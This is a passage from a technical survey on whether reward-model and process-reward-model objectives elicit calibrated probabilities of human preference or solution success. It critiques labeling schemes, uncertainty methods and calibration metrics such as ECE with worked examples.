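for some token-level score $S$. They insist that they are not merely copying the response's label to every position, and describe the result as a series of local comparisons, each conditional on the text so far. In the loss, however, the winner at every position is the response that won overall.

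We can work out what this elicits. At each position the policy's probabilities imply odds $R$ against the first response, and the loss for a win by that response is $R\,h'(R) - h(R) - h'(1/R)$, where $h$ is a strictly convex function of the developer's choice. For a win by the second response, $R$ and $1/R$ trade places. If the first response goes on to win with probability $q_t$, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

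$$R = \frac{1 - q_t}{q_t}$$

for every such $h$. So the objective is strictly proper, but for the chance that the complete response wins given the text up to and including the current tokens. That is the quantity in Rashid and colleagues' result, and it isn't a preference between two tokens.

Some of $q_t$ reflects which response was already ahead, since the two tokens follow different text. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this with a term that depends only on the earlier text. They estimate the term with a small extra network or from the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. This keeps the latest token from getting credit for the whole response's lead.

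Their account of how the positions fit together is less convincing. They define the probability that one partial response beats another as the product of its token-level probabilities, even though all the positions share a single label. If $q_t$ is 0.7 at three positions in a row, the product gives the first response 0.34 and the second 0.03, which sum to only 0.37. Rescaling them to sum to one raises the first response's probability to 0.93, although it wins 70% of the time. The proof that the method finds the optimal policy relies on this product rule, so it doesn't carry over to real preference data.

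Averaged over six general benchmarks, the method's two versions scored 70.5 and 70.4 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 66.2 for DPO and 67.9 for the best earlier method. These scores are for the policy, and nobody measured whether its token probabilities matched $q_t$.

### Predicting success from a partial solution

In mathematics one can check the final answer, which allows a simpler objective. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores the steps of a solution as well as its result. One way to train it is to let $z = 1$ if the final answer is correct and have the model predict $z$ from every partial solution, using the log score. The optimum is

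$$V(s_t) = P(\text{the final answer is correct} \mid s_t).$$

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes the version that takes the least labeling effort, which copies the final answer's label to every intermediate step. Across many solutions that share a step, these labels average out to the step's true success rate. Individual labels can still be wrong, since a flawless first step gets a 0 whenever the solution later goes wrong, but these errors are noise and not bias. However, twenty steps from one solution supply only one independent outcome, so the reward model can easily overfit.

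Predicting the chance of success, $V$, also lets a developer assign credit by rewarding each step for the change in $V$ that it causes. If $V$ goes from 0.5 to 0.8, stays at 0.8 and ends at 1, the three steps earn 0.3, 0 and 0.2. These rewards add up to the outcome minus the starting chance of success, and the loss elicits each of them.

But the outcome depends on which model finishes the solution. Given the same half-written proof, a strong model might succeed 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. A PRM trained on equal numbers of continuations from both will predict 0.6, which is wrong for each. The same error arises when a policy improves during training, because $V$ still estimates the success rate of the policy that generated the data. An honest estimator of success needs either fresh data from the current policy or the policy's identity as an input.

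### Labels from sampled continuations

Developers have a language model finish each partial solution several times to get more than one outcome per step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual ways to turn these outcomes into a label for the step. *Soft estimation* uses the share of continuations that reach the right answer, while *hard estimation* assigns a label of 1 if any continuation does. Developers typically train on either label with the same cross-entropy loss.

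Soft labels elicit the chance of success, because the expected share equals that chance. Hard labels elicit the chance of at least one success. With eight continuations and a true chance of $p$, that is $1 - (1-p)^8$:

| True chance of success | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited by the share of eight | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Elicited by any of eight | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.996 |

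A step that leads to the right answer one time in five gets a value of 0.83. As with majority labels, the distortion grows as the developer spends more on labels, and the loss doesn't cause it. The developer can invert the formula if the number of continuations is fixed and known, but for steps with a true success rate above about 0.5, the elicited values are so close to 1 that a trained model can't separate them.

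*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, recommends hard labels. With eight continuations per step, hard and soft labels initially performed about equally well. Hard labels did substantially better after the team removed steps on which the sampled continuations and another source of labels disagreed. One of the team's explanations is that many completely correct steps get soft labels below 1, which makes correct and incorrect steps harder to distinguish.

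This argument is reasonable because the team wants to know whether a step is correct, not how often it leads to success. A correct step in a hard problem may lead to success only 20% of the time, so 0.83 is closer to the truth than 0.2. Neither label really measures correctness, though. If the policy succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step, hard estimation marks the step wrong 66% of the time, and it marks a faulty step right if the policy recovers from the mistake even once. A judge could instead estimate the probability that a step is correct directly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* does this and gets a slightly better Brier score than a dedicated PRM (0.041 against 0.051).

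Cleaning the labels can change their meaning too. *Athena* (2025) has a weak and a strong model complete the solution from each step and keeps only the labels on which they agree. This removes many errors, but it also removes the steps from which only the strong model can succeed, so the remaining labels no longer give either model's success rate. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that positive hard labels are least reliable when they rest on only one or two successes, and proposes using the average success share to identify solutions with trustworthy labels. Selecting solutions this way will also favour those that were lucky in the sampling, which will raise the elicited probabilities.

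When a soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, its uncertainty depends on the number of continuations, which cross-entropy ignores unless the developer weights by it. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains on about 200,000 solutions with such labels, and describes shares near 0.5 as uncertain estimates that naturally have less influence on training. But a share of 0.5 from a thousand continuations is a precise estimate of an even chance, and if the model currently predicts 0.99, it should and will get a strong correction.

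### How far process reward models overestimate

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested how well the scores of process reward models (PRMs) estimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed. They cut solutions from six language models at intermediate steps and sampled many continuations of each from the model that wrote the solution. They then compared the share that succeeded with the PRM's score. Their main PRM, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was then among the best small open ones, overestimated the chance of success, especially on the AIME competition problems.

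The table gives the mean squared difference between the score and the success share, before and after Park and colleagues' repair. They call this difference a Brier score, but the target is a share rather than a single 0 or 1 outcome, so an honest model could get close to zero.

| Policy | MATH500: solves | Before | After | AIME: solves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.4% | 0.194 | 0.003 |
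| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.205 | 0.121 | 2.7% | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.161 | 0.089 | 7.8% | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.154 | 0.127 | 9.3% | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.148 | 0.083 | 14.1% | 0.414 | 0.069 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.101 | 0.082 | 8.9% | 0.289 | 0.072 |

("Solves" is the share of problems that the policy gets right with one attempt.)

Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker policies and harder problems. On MATH500, the error falls steadily as the policy gets stronger, as expected if the PRM has no information about which policy will finish the solution. On AIME, the pattern is nearly the reverse, and the policy that solves the most problems has the largest error, almost all of it overestimation. Perhaps stronger policies write wrong solutions that look more convincing, but they don't test this.

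Temperature scaling and two similar corrections worked for some weak policies but generally failed on AIME, because they adjust all scores in the same way. Park and colleagues instead replaced the PRM's final layer and trained it on success shares from 500 problems, separately for each policy. The new layer predicts several *quantiles* of the success share, such as the value that the share falls below 10% of the time. For the quantile at level $b$, the loss on a prediction $\hat r$ and an observed share $\tilde p$ is

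$$b\,\max(0,\ \tilde p - \hat r) + (1 - b)\,\max(0,\ \hat r - \tilde p).$$

At $b = 0.5$ this is half the absolute error, which rewarded exaggeration when the labels were 0 or 1. It is less harmful here because the labels are shares, but it still elicits a median, and an honest estimator needs the mean. With eight continuations, the median share is 0.125 for a step with a true chance of 0.2, and 0 for a step with a true chance of 0.05. With one continuation per step, the labels would again be 0 or 1, and every prediction would go to one of those values.

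The repair reduced the error for all six policies on both benchmarks. The largest improvement, from 0.194 to 0.003, is also the easiest to achieve, because that policy solves only 0.4% of the problems and a model that always predicted 0 would do about as well. The improvements for the stronger policies on AIME are better evidence that the repair works.

The lower quantiles had a practical purpose. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a developer who wants at least one success with probability $C$ needs about

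$$N = \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

attempts. For $C = 0.99$ and $p = 0.2$, that is 21. A model that reports 0.83 for the same problem asks for three, and three attempts succeed only 49% of the time. Something like this happened with the uncalibrated PRM. It requested about one attempt per MATH500 problem, and the smallest Llama model solved 22.8% of them, compared with 47.6% when the PRM picked the best of 64 attempts. After the repair, with the 10% quantile in place of $p$, the model solved 46.2% using 64% of the attempts.

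Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, found the same optimism and criticised the earlier repair for estimating each quantile separately. Its predicted 80% quantile can therefore fall below its 70% one, and developers can't request a quantile that wasn't in training. The paper's alternative learns the whole quantile curve at once and prevents it from decreasing. It had better Brier scores and ECE than the earlier repair when the PRM ranked solutions reliably. Some of that advantage may come from the scoring, because the paper used the mean of the predicted distribution for its own method but the median for the earlier one, and the mean minimises expected squared error.

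## Objectives that ask for a distribution over rewards

When a reward model outputs 0.5 for a pair, people may be split on it, or the training data may have contained nothing similar. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. More votes would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. A single probability can't distinguish the two kinds. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for generative models in general.

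A strictly proper loss on single votes doesn't separate them either. If $p^*$ could be any of several values, the report with the lowest expected loss is their average, however far apart they are. The best report is 0.5 in every row below:

| Possible values of $p^*$ | Variance from rater disagreement | Variance from ignorance of $p^*$ | Expected information from one more vote |
|---|---|---|---|
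| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

The two variances always add up to 0.25, because for an average $m$

$$m(1 - m) = \mathbb{E}[p^*(1 - p^*)] + \mathrm{Var}(p^*).$$

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) builds measures of both kinds of uncertainty from scoring rules. Epistemic uncertainty can be measured as the expected extra loss from reporting the average instead of $p^*$. This loss is the variance in the third column under the Brier score and the information in the last column under the log score.

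The difference matters to anyone buying labels, since another vote on the first pair adds no information. It also matters in policy training, where the effect of penalising uncertain rewards depends on the kind of uncertainty. Several objectives therefore have the reward model output more than one number. The extra numbers are meaningful only if the labels can determine them.

### Ratings inferred from preferences

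The ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM) from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reads one response at a time and gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. These are the language model's own probabilities for the nine digit tokens, rescaled to add up to one. The predicted preference is the chance that a rating drawn for the first response beats a rating drawn independently for the second:

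$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_1(i) \sum_{j < i} p_2(j).$$

Training minimises the negative log of this probability for the chosen response. Bradley-Terry is a special case where the ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of fixed width, so the model learns only their positions.

Since the loss is a log score, a pair with $p^* = 0.7$ reaches its minimum when the first rating is higher 70% of the time, the second is higher 30% of the time, and they never tie. But many rating distributions achieve this:

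| Ratings of first response | Ratings of second response | First rated higher | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (70%) or 1 (30%) | always 5 | 70% | 6.6 and 5.0 |
| always 5 | 1 (70%) or 9 (30%) | 70% | 5.0 and 3.4 |
| 6 (70%) or 1 (30%) | always 5 | 70% | 4.5 and 5.0 |

All the spread belongs to the first response in the first row and to the second response in the second row. In the third row, the less popular response has the higher average rating. OPRM uses the average rating as its reward, so a model at the minimum of its loss could still rank this pair in the wrong order. Comparisons with other responses narrow the range of possible distributions, but the loss depends only on the order of the ratings, not the distance between them.

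The paper interprets a wide distribution as a sign of low confidence or of disagreement between annotators. But part of the width comes from the loss itself, whose inner sum excludes ties and so gives neither response credit for them. If the model cannot distinguish two responses and gives them the same distribution, the loss is lowest when that distribution is uniform over all nine ratings, even if every rater would give both responses a 5. Each response then has a 44% chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is 11%. Counting a tie as half a win for each response would remove this incentive to widen the distribution.

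One advantage over Bradley-Terry is that rating distributions can represent weak cycles. If A's rating is 2, 4 or 9, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7, all equally likely, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 56% of the time. But if the ratings are independent, the three win rates in such a cycle can't all be much above 62%.

### Adding quality labels

Preferences alone leave the scale loose, so the paper adds a label of "bad", "normal" or "good" for each response and assigns three ratings to each level. *Region tuning* counts only the rating combinations that match both labels. For a good response preferred to a bad one, the probability in the loss becomes

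$$P(s_1 \in \{7, 8, 9\}) \times P(s_2 \in \{1, 2, 3\}).$$

Its negative logarithm is the sum of two log scores, one for each response's level. This sum is strictly proper, so it elicits how often labellers assign each level. But it doesn't favour a 9 over a 7, which the paper treats as a defect. The final version, *region flooding tuning*, adds neighbouring combinations to each region until it forms a triangle, which again pushes the two ratings apart. The enlarged regions overlap, so one combination can count towards several labels, and the loss no longer elicits the label frequencies exactly.

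On RewardBench, the expected calibration error was 26.7% for the base model (a 32-billion-parameter Qwen), 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% after region flooding tuning. These figures compare the model's probabilities for the three levels with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked, so they concern whether a response is good, not how many people prefer it to another. Accuracy on the levels also rose, from 69.6% to 81.0% and then 90.9%, which by itself tends to lower the calibration error of an overconfident model. Accuracy on pairs fell slightly, from 91.3% for OPRM to 88.9% with the tuning.

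The quality labels for general data came from averaged GPT-4o scores, with manual corrections for tasks such as mathematics and coding. The model's distribution over levels therefore mostly describes GPT-4o's grading. The paper also defines disagreement narrowly, as annotators agreeing on which response is better but not on how much better it is. If the labels rate the chosen response below the rejected one, the paper treats the pair as an error and drops it. Such pairs made up less than 0.1% of the data.

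### Ratings taken from users

A loss can determine a rating distribution if the training data contain ratings. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, extracted 186,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model read each user's next message and sorted it into levels, from 1 for an explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. The reward model then learns the chance that the level $y$ exceeds each threshold:

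$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Big[\mathbf{1}[y > k] \log P(y > k) + \mathbf{1}[y \le k] \log\big(1 - P(y > k)\big)\Big].$$

This objective is a sum of three log scores on yes/no events, so it is minimized only when the model predicts the true chance of passing each threshold. Those three chances determine the whole distribution. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, levels 1 to 4 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, and the reward, which is the expected level, is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward has no arbitrary constant for each prompt. On 948 held-out responses to different prompts, WildReward was better than several Bradley-Terry models at separating responses users liked from ones they disliked.

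The spread in this distribution represents disagreement among the users who reacted, as far as the model can predict it from the conversation. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% contained no feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Users also complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels for this reason, so the target is no longer simply how users react. Without those corrections, the smaller model's accuracy on pairs where a refusal was the right answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

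Even a perfect rating distribution for each response doesn't determine $p^*$, because it doesn't include how the same person rates both responses. Suppose half of all users rate response A at 4 and B at 3, while the other half are stricter and rate A at 2 and B at 1. Everybody prefers A, so $p^* = 1$, but a random rating of A has only a 75% chance of being higher than an independent random rating of B. OPRM learns from preferences, so it can fit $p^* = 1$ here, but only by moving its ratings away from those that people would give.

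Peng and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 2.8% for WildReward on pairs from the benchmark RM-Bench, against 8.8% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. To get probabilities, they fitted a two-parameter sigmoid to WildReward's score gaps on half of the data and measured the error on the other half. A low error after this fit means that accuracy rises with the score gap roughly along a sigmoid. It doesn't show that the ordinal loss produced honest pair probabilities, and the comparison is fair only if ArmoRM's score gaps were corrected in the same way.

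### A mean and a variance

Another family of models outputs a mean reward $r$ and a variance $s^2$ for each response. If the rewards are Gaussian and independent, the predicted preference is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \mathbb{E}\,\sigma(r_1 - r_2 + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ s_1^2 + s_2^2).$$

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes this as a smoothed sigmoid. A larger variance flattens the curve and moves the prediction closer to 0.5.

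Maximum likelihood is again the log score, so it elicits $p^*$. But $p^*$ is only one number per pair, and the model fits two numbers to it, a mean gap and a total variance. For $p^* = 0.7$, the optimal mean gap is 0.85 with no variance, about 1.4 with a total variance of 4, and about 2.3 with a total variance of 16. All three combinations have the same loss on every possible vote.

Comparisons among several responses to one prompt constrain the variances somewhat. If people prefer A to B and B to C 70% of the time each, Bradley-Terry predicts that they prefer A to C 84.5% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, a variance of about 2.5 on both A and C, with none on B, fits all three preference probabilities, but so do many other combinations. With $n$ responses, there are $n - 1$ mean gaps and $n$ variances to fit to $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities. The probabilities outnumber the unknowns only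 when there are at least five responses, and even five responses require estimating ten probabilities with many votes each. A network can use information from other prompts, but the variance then reflects how the network generalises. The variance will also absorb any other departure from Bradley-Terry, such as raters noticing different features in different comparisons.

Numerical ratings would solve most of this. The Gaussian log-likelihood of the ratings is maximized at their true mean and variance, so it elicits both. The variance would measure disagreement among raters, and it would not shrink with more data.

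### Asking for a belief about the probability

A model can express epistemic uncertainty directly by making a *second-order* prediction, which is a distribution $Q$ over the possible values of $p^*$. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue that no loss $L(Q, z)$ that compares $Q$ with a single vote $z$ is lowest on average when $Q$ matches the evidence.

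The core of the argument takes one line. Suppose a forecaster's actual belief about $p^*$ is $Q$, with average $m$, and she reports $\hat Q$. Her expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\big[p\,L(\hat Q, 1) + (1 - p)\,L(\hat Q, 0)\big] = m\,L(\hat Q, 1) + (1 - m)\,L(\hat Q, 0).$$

The forecaster's expected loss depends on her belief about $p^*$ only through its average. A forecaster who is certain that $p^* = 0.5$ therefore expects the same loss from every report as one who thinks $p^*$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Because the same reports are best for both, no loss of this kind can be strictly proper.

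Bengs and colleagues also state, too strongly, that such a loss can't even be proper if either of two conditions holds. One condition is that a report has a lower loss exactly when its average gives the observed outcome more probability. The Brier score of the average, $(m - z)^2$, meets this condition and ignores the spread, but it is still proper because no report does better than the true belief. The result that matters for reward models follows from the equation above alone.

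The losses that people actually use don't ignore the spread, but they set it for the wrong reasons. A common design takes the average loss over $Q$ and adds $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $Q$ from the uniform distribution. Without the added term, the expected Brier loss is $(m - z)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Q)$, so the best report always has zero variance. With it, the best $Q$ is approximately a bell curve around the observed frequency with variance $\lambda/2$. The number of votes doesn't appear in that expression. For $\lambda = 0.02$:

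| Votes for first response | Standard deviation of best report | Standard deviation of Bayesian posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

(The posterior starts from a uniform prior.)

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, concluded that the existing losses encourage a learner to report more or less confidence than it should have, and that the reported uncertainty doesn't decrease with more data.

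The repair is easy for a single pair. With the log score and $\lambda = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of votes, the best $Q$ is exactly the Bayesian posterior. But a reward model rarely sees the same pair twice, so someone has to decide how much votes on other pairs count as evidence about this one. No loss on the votes can determine that. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty is necessarily Bayesian and requires a prior, which influences the answer.

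### Two votes on the same pair

The impossibility argument assumes that the loss sees one outcome at a time. Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict two independent outcomes for the same input. For preferences, this means two raters voting on the same pair of responses. A log score on both votes elicits the chance that both raters choose the first response, and among pairs that the model treats alike,

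$$\mathrm{Var}(p^*) = P(\text{both choose the first}) - P(\text{one rater chooses the first})^2.$$

Suppose the model treats a large group of pairs alike and people choose the first response half the time overall. If $p^*$ is 0.5 for every pair in the group, both raters choose the first response 25% of the time, and the variance of $p^*$ is zero. If $p^*$ is 0.1 for half the pairs and 0.9 for the rest, they both choose it 41% of the time, and the variance is 0.16. In this second case, the first rater's vote helps predict the second rater's. After one vote for the first response, the chance of another is 82%, compared with 50% in the first case. The paper's title refers to the fact that a model that already predicts $p^*$ gains nothing from seeing the other rater's answer.

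This kind of ignorance separates a calibrated reward model from an honest one. Single votes would not reveal that a calibrated model uses only response length. If two raters voted on each pair of responses, the model's honest prediction of both votes together would reveal how much $p^*$ varies among pairs with the same lengths. For a calibrated model, that variance equals the mean squared distance between its probability and $p^*$.

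Two votes per pair determine the variance of $p^*$ but not the rest of its distribution, and each further moment needs another vote. The votes must also be independent. If one annotator supplies both, or an AI judge repeats its verdict, their agreement will inflate the estimated variance and make the model seem less certain about $p^*$ than it should be. The two-vote prediction also comes from a trained network, so it can be right on average for pairs like those in the training data and still fail on an unusual response that a policy finds later.

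Without paired votes, developers usually turn to approximations of the Bayesian approach.

### Ensembles and curvature

*RewardUQ* compares four of them. All start from the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and then add a source of variation:

| Method | Where the spread comes from |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of small trained adjustments to all the language model's layers |
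| DPO with dropout | 20 random masks that switch off parts of one policy's final internal state |
| Bayesian linear head | curvature of the loss around one fitted linear layer |

Each member of an ensemble is trained with a strictly proper loss. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, every member would reach the log odds of $p^*$ and their disagreement about the gap would vanish, as epistemic uncertainty should. (Pairwise-calibrated ensembles are an exception, because their members are meant to keep disagreeing as people do.) With limited data, the loss on the votes does not favour any particular amount of disagreement, so the amount depends on the random starting weights, the learning rate and any penalty that keeps the members apart.

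Disagreement about individual rewards can also be meaningless. If one ensemble member scores two responses 2.00 and 1.15, and another scores them −3.00 and −3.85, both predict a 70% preference for the first response. Yet each response's reward has a standard deviation of 3.5 across the two members, because adding a constant to all of a member's rewards doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero, a step it describes as crucial and often missed.

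The constant matters even more because of how the paper computes its bounds. It gives each reward an interval of $\beta$ standard deviations on either side. The upper bound on the preference probability is the sigmoid of the difference between the first response's highest reward and the second's lowest. With $\beta = 2$, which the paper uses for the ensemble of heads, the two members above would produce an interval from nearly 0 to nearly 1, even though they agree on the probability. Using the standard deviation of the gap between the two rewards, instead of the standard deviation of each reward, would avoid this.

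The Bayesian linear head uses a *Laplace approximation*, which fits a bell curve to the posterior at its peak. The more sharply the loss curves there, the narrower the bell. For a single pair with $n$ votes and a weak prior, the standard deviation of the gap is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p^*(1 - p^*)}},$$

which for $p^* = 0.7$ is 0.69 after ten votes and 0.22 after a hundred. Uncertainty now shrinks with data at the proper rate, if the linear model is right. For responses in general, the calculation depends on the language model's internal features. If the compared responses never differed along some feature, the votes contain no evidence about it and the prior alone sets the uncertainty.

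To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and omits the factor $p^*(1 - p^*)$. The standard deviation after ten votes then drops from 0.69 to 0.32, and the uncertainty depends only on which responses people compared, not on how they voted. Omitting the factor is reasonable for choosing what to label next, but it makes the width of the bounds arbitrary. The paper uses a different multiplier for this method ($\beta = 0.5$).

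A more complete posterior is possible for small networks. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) update a Gaussian distribution over the reward model's weights after each vote, using a Kalman filter restricted to a few directions. They then ask for a vote on the comparison with the largest expected information, the quantity in the last column of the opening table. On simulated control tasks, their method matched or beat four other Bayesian methods, including ensembles and dropout, on calibration and the number of labels needed. They did not test language models.

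### Testing the bounds

*RewardUQ* trains its four methods on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tests them on RewardBench. It measures the bounds with an *expected bound calibration error* (EBCE). To compute it, sort the $N$ predictions into bins by upper bound, and compare the average bound $\bar u_m$ in each bin with the observed frequency $\bar z_m$:

$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \max(\bar z_m - \bar u_m,\ 0).$$

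Only an upper bound that is too low adds to the error. Lower bounds need no separate test, since each pair appears in both orders and the lower bound for one order gives the upper bound for the other.

With two representative models, of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all methods had a bound error below 0.01 and an ordinary calibration error below 0.10. Across all settings, the bound error typically stayed below 0.04 and the ordinary calibration error below 0.10. One exception was the ensemble of heads on a 32-billion-parameter model, where the bound error rose sharply.

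These numbers offer limited reassurance because a perfect EBCE is easy to get. An interval from 0 to 1 for every pair achieves it, as does a zero-width interval around any calibrated prediction, including a constant 0.5 on pairs in random order. The second case is more worrying because the zero width implies no epistemic uncertainty, even though the model's probability may be wrong on every pair. EBCE compares the bounds with average frequencies, so it doesn't test whether they contain $p^*$ for individual pairs, which would require several votes per pair.

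The paper uses a second score to guard against uselessly wide intervals. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The score rises for confident correct predictions and falls for confident wrong ones. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the three datasets.

Model size and initialisation made more difference than the choice of method. Larger models generally scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to larger models being more overconfident. Starting from a language model already tuned as a reward model helped most for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. When they started from a generic language model, those two did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adjust the features. Most earlier work started from generic models,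 and the paper suggests that starting from a reward model could have improved the results.

The tuned starting models were already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. A Bayesian head added to one of these models is fitted only to the new comparisons, with the model's features held fixed. Its uncertainty estimate therefore doesn't account for what the model learned from the earlier pairs or for any errors they introduced into the features.

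## How well calibrated trained reward models are

Few researchers have checked trained reward models against several human votes per pair. Most published figures are expected calibration errors on benchmarks with one accepted answer, and the way people compute them can make an overconfident model look better than an honest one.

### Measuring calibration on preference pairs

Preference datasets usually store each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. If ECE is computed on the model's probability for the chosen response, the observed frequency is 1 in every bin, because the chosen response is always the preferred one. ECE then equals one minus the average of that probability. This is absolute error again, which rewards exaggerated probabilities.

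An appendix to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), a comparison of preference datasets, points out that only a model whose probabilities are all 0 or 1 can reach zero error this way. Its remedy is to enter every pair twice, once in each order, with an outcome of 1 when the chosen response comes first and 0 when it comes second. For a test set of 70–30 pairs, the two methods give:

| Model's reports | ECE, chosen response always first | ECE, both orders | Mean squared distance from $p^*$ |
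|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 (honest) | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 or 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

When both orders are counted, the honest model scores better than the one that is always certain but still ties with the one that ignores its input. The same appendix reports a similar result in practice for reward models trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, where adding label noise lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench. Flipping a fifth of the labels confines the elicited probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.8, and at 50% noise the labels contain no information, so the predictions collapse to about 0.5. A developer who chose by ECE alone would have picked the model trained on the most corrupted data. Park and colleagues give the same warning about binned measures for process reward models.

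Calibration results also depend on what the test labels mean. Each RewardBench pair has one accepted answer, so the benchmark tests whether a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, it should be right on 70% of the pairs where its confidence is 0.7. A model could pass that test and still assign a probability of 0.95 to one answer on questions of taste that split people evenly. The low calibration errors for *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (5.2%), for Peng and colleagues (2.8%) and in *RewardUQ* (mostly below 10%) all come from benchmarks of this kind.

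When raters disagree, a model that honestly reports their split looks underconfident if it is scored against the majority label, as in *Judging with Confidence*. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) makes the same point about a model that correctly reports a 62/25/13 split among annotators.

Two independent votes per pair avoid these problems. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the votes and $q$ is the model's report, then

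$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q - z_1)(q - z_2)\big] = (q - p^*)^2,$$

because the expected product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. For the model that always reports 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the votes agree (58% of the time on a 70–30 pair) and −0.25 when they don't, which averages to the 0.04 in the table. This estimate needs no bins, and only an honest model brings it to zero.

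### Pairs that divide the raters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, come closest to such a test. They used the individual votes behind two public datasets: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where they had only slight preferences. The paper attributes most of this disagreement to differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, rather than to annotators' mistakes.

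They then trained Bradley-Terry models with 8 billion parameters, once on majority labels and once on every vote. On 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, they measured the average probability that each model gave to the response it preferred:

| Annotators' votes | MultiPref, trained on majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, trained on majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
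| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Training on every vote made the models less confident about ties, as the theory predicts. But Zhang and colleagues report that the models were about as decisive when annotators disagreed as when annotators agreed, whichever labels the models had trained on. Larger public models behaved similarly. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave its preferred response a probability of 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed and 0.76 on ties. A model trained to predict aggregated 1-to-5 ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one response and others the other.

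This is good evidence that ordinary reward models are poor at recognising divisive pairs, but it doesn't show how far their probabilities are from $p^*$. The probability a model gives the response it prefers is never below 0.5, so random errors on an evenly split pair always look like confidence. The groups are also rough, because four annotators are unanimous on a 70–30 pair 25% of the time. The "agreed" group therefore includes pairs that would divide a larger panel, and even an honest model's probabilities would differ less between the groups than the votes do.

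Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a distribution of ratings. These were better at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score depends only on how the pairs are ranked, so it doesn't test whether the predicted probabilities are accurate either.

### Anthropic's 2022 preference models

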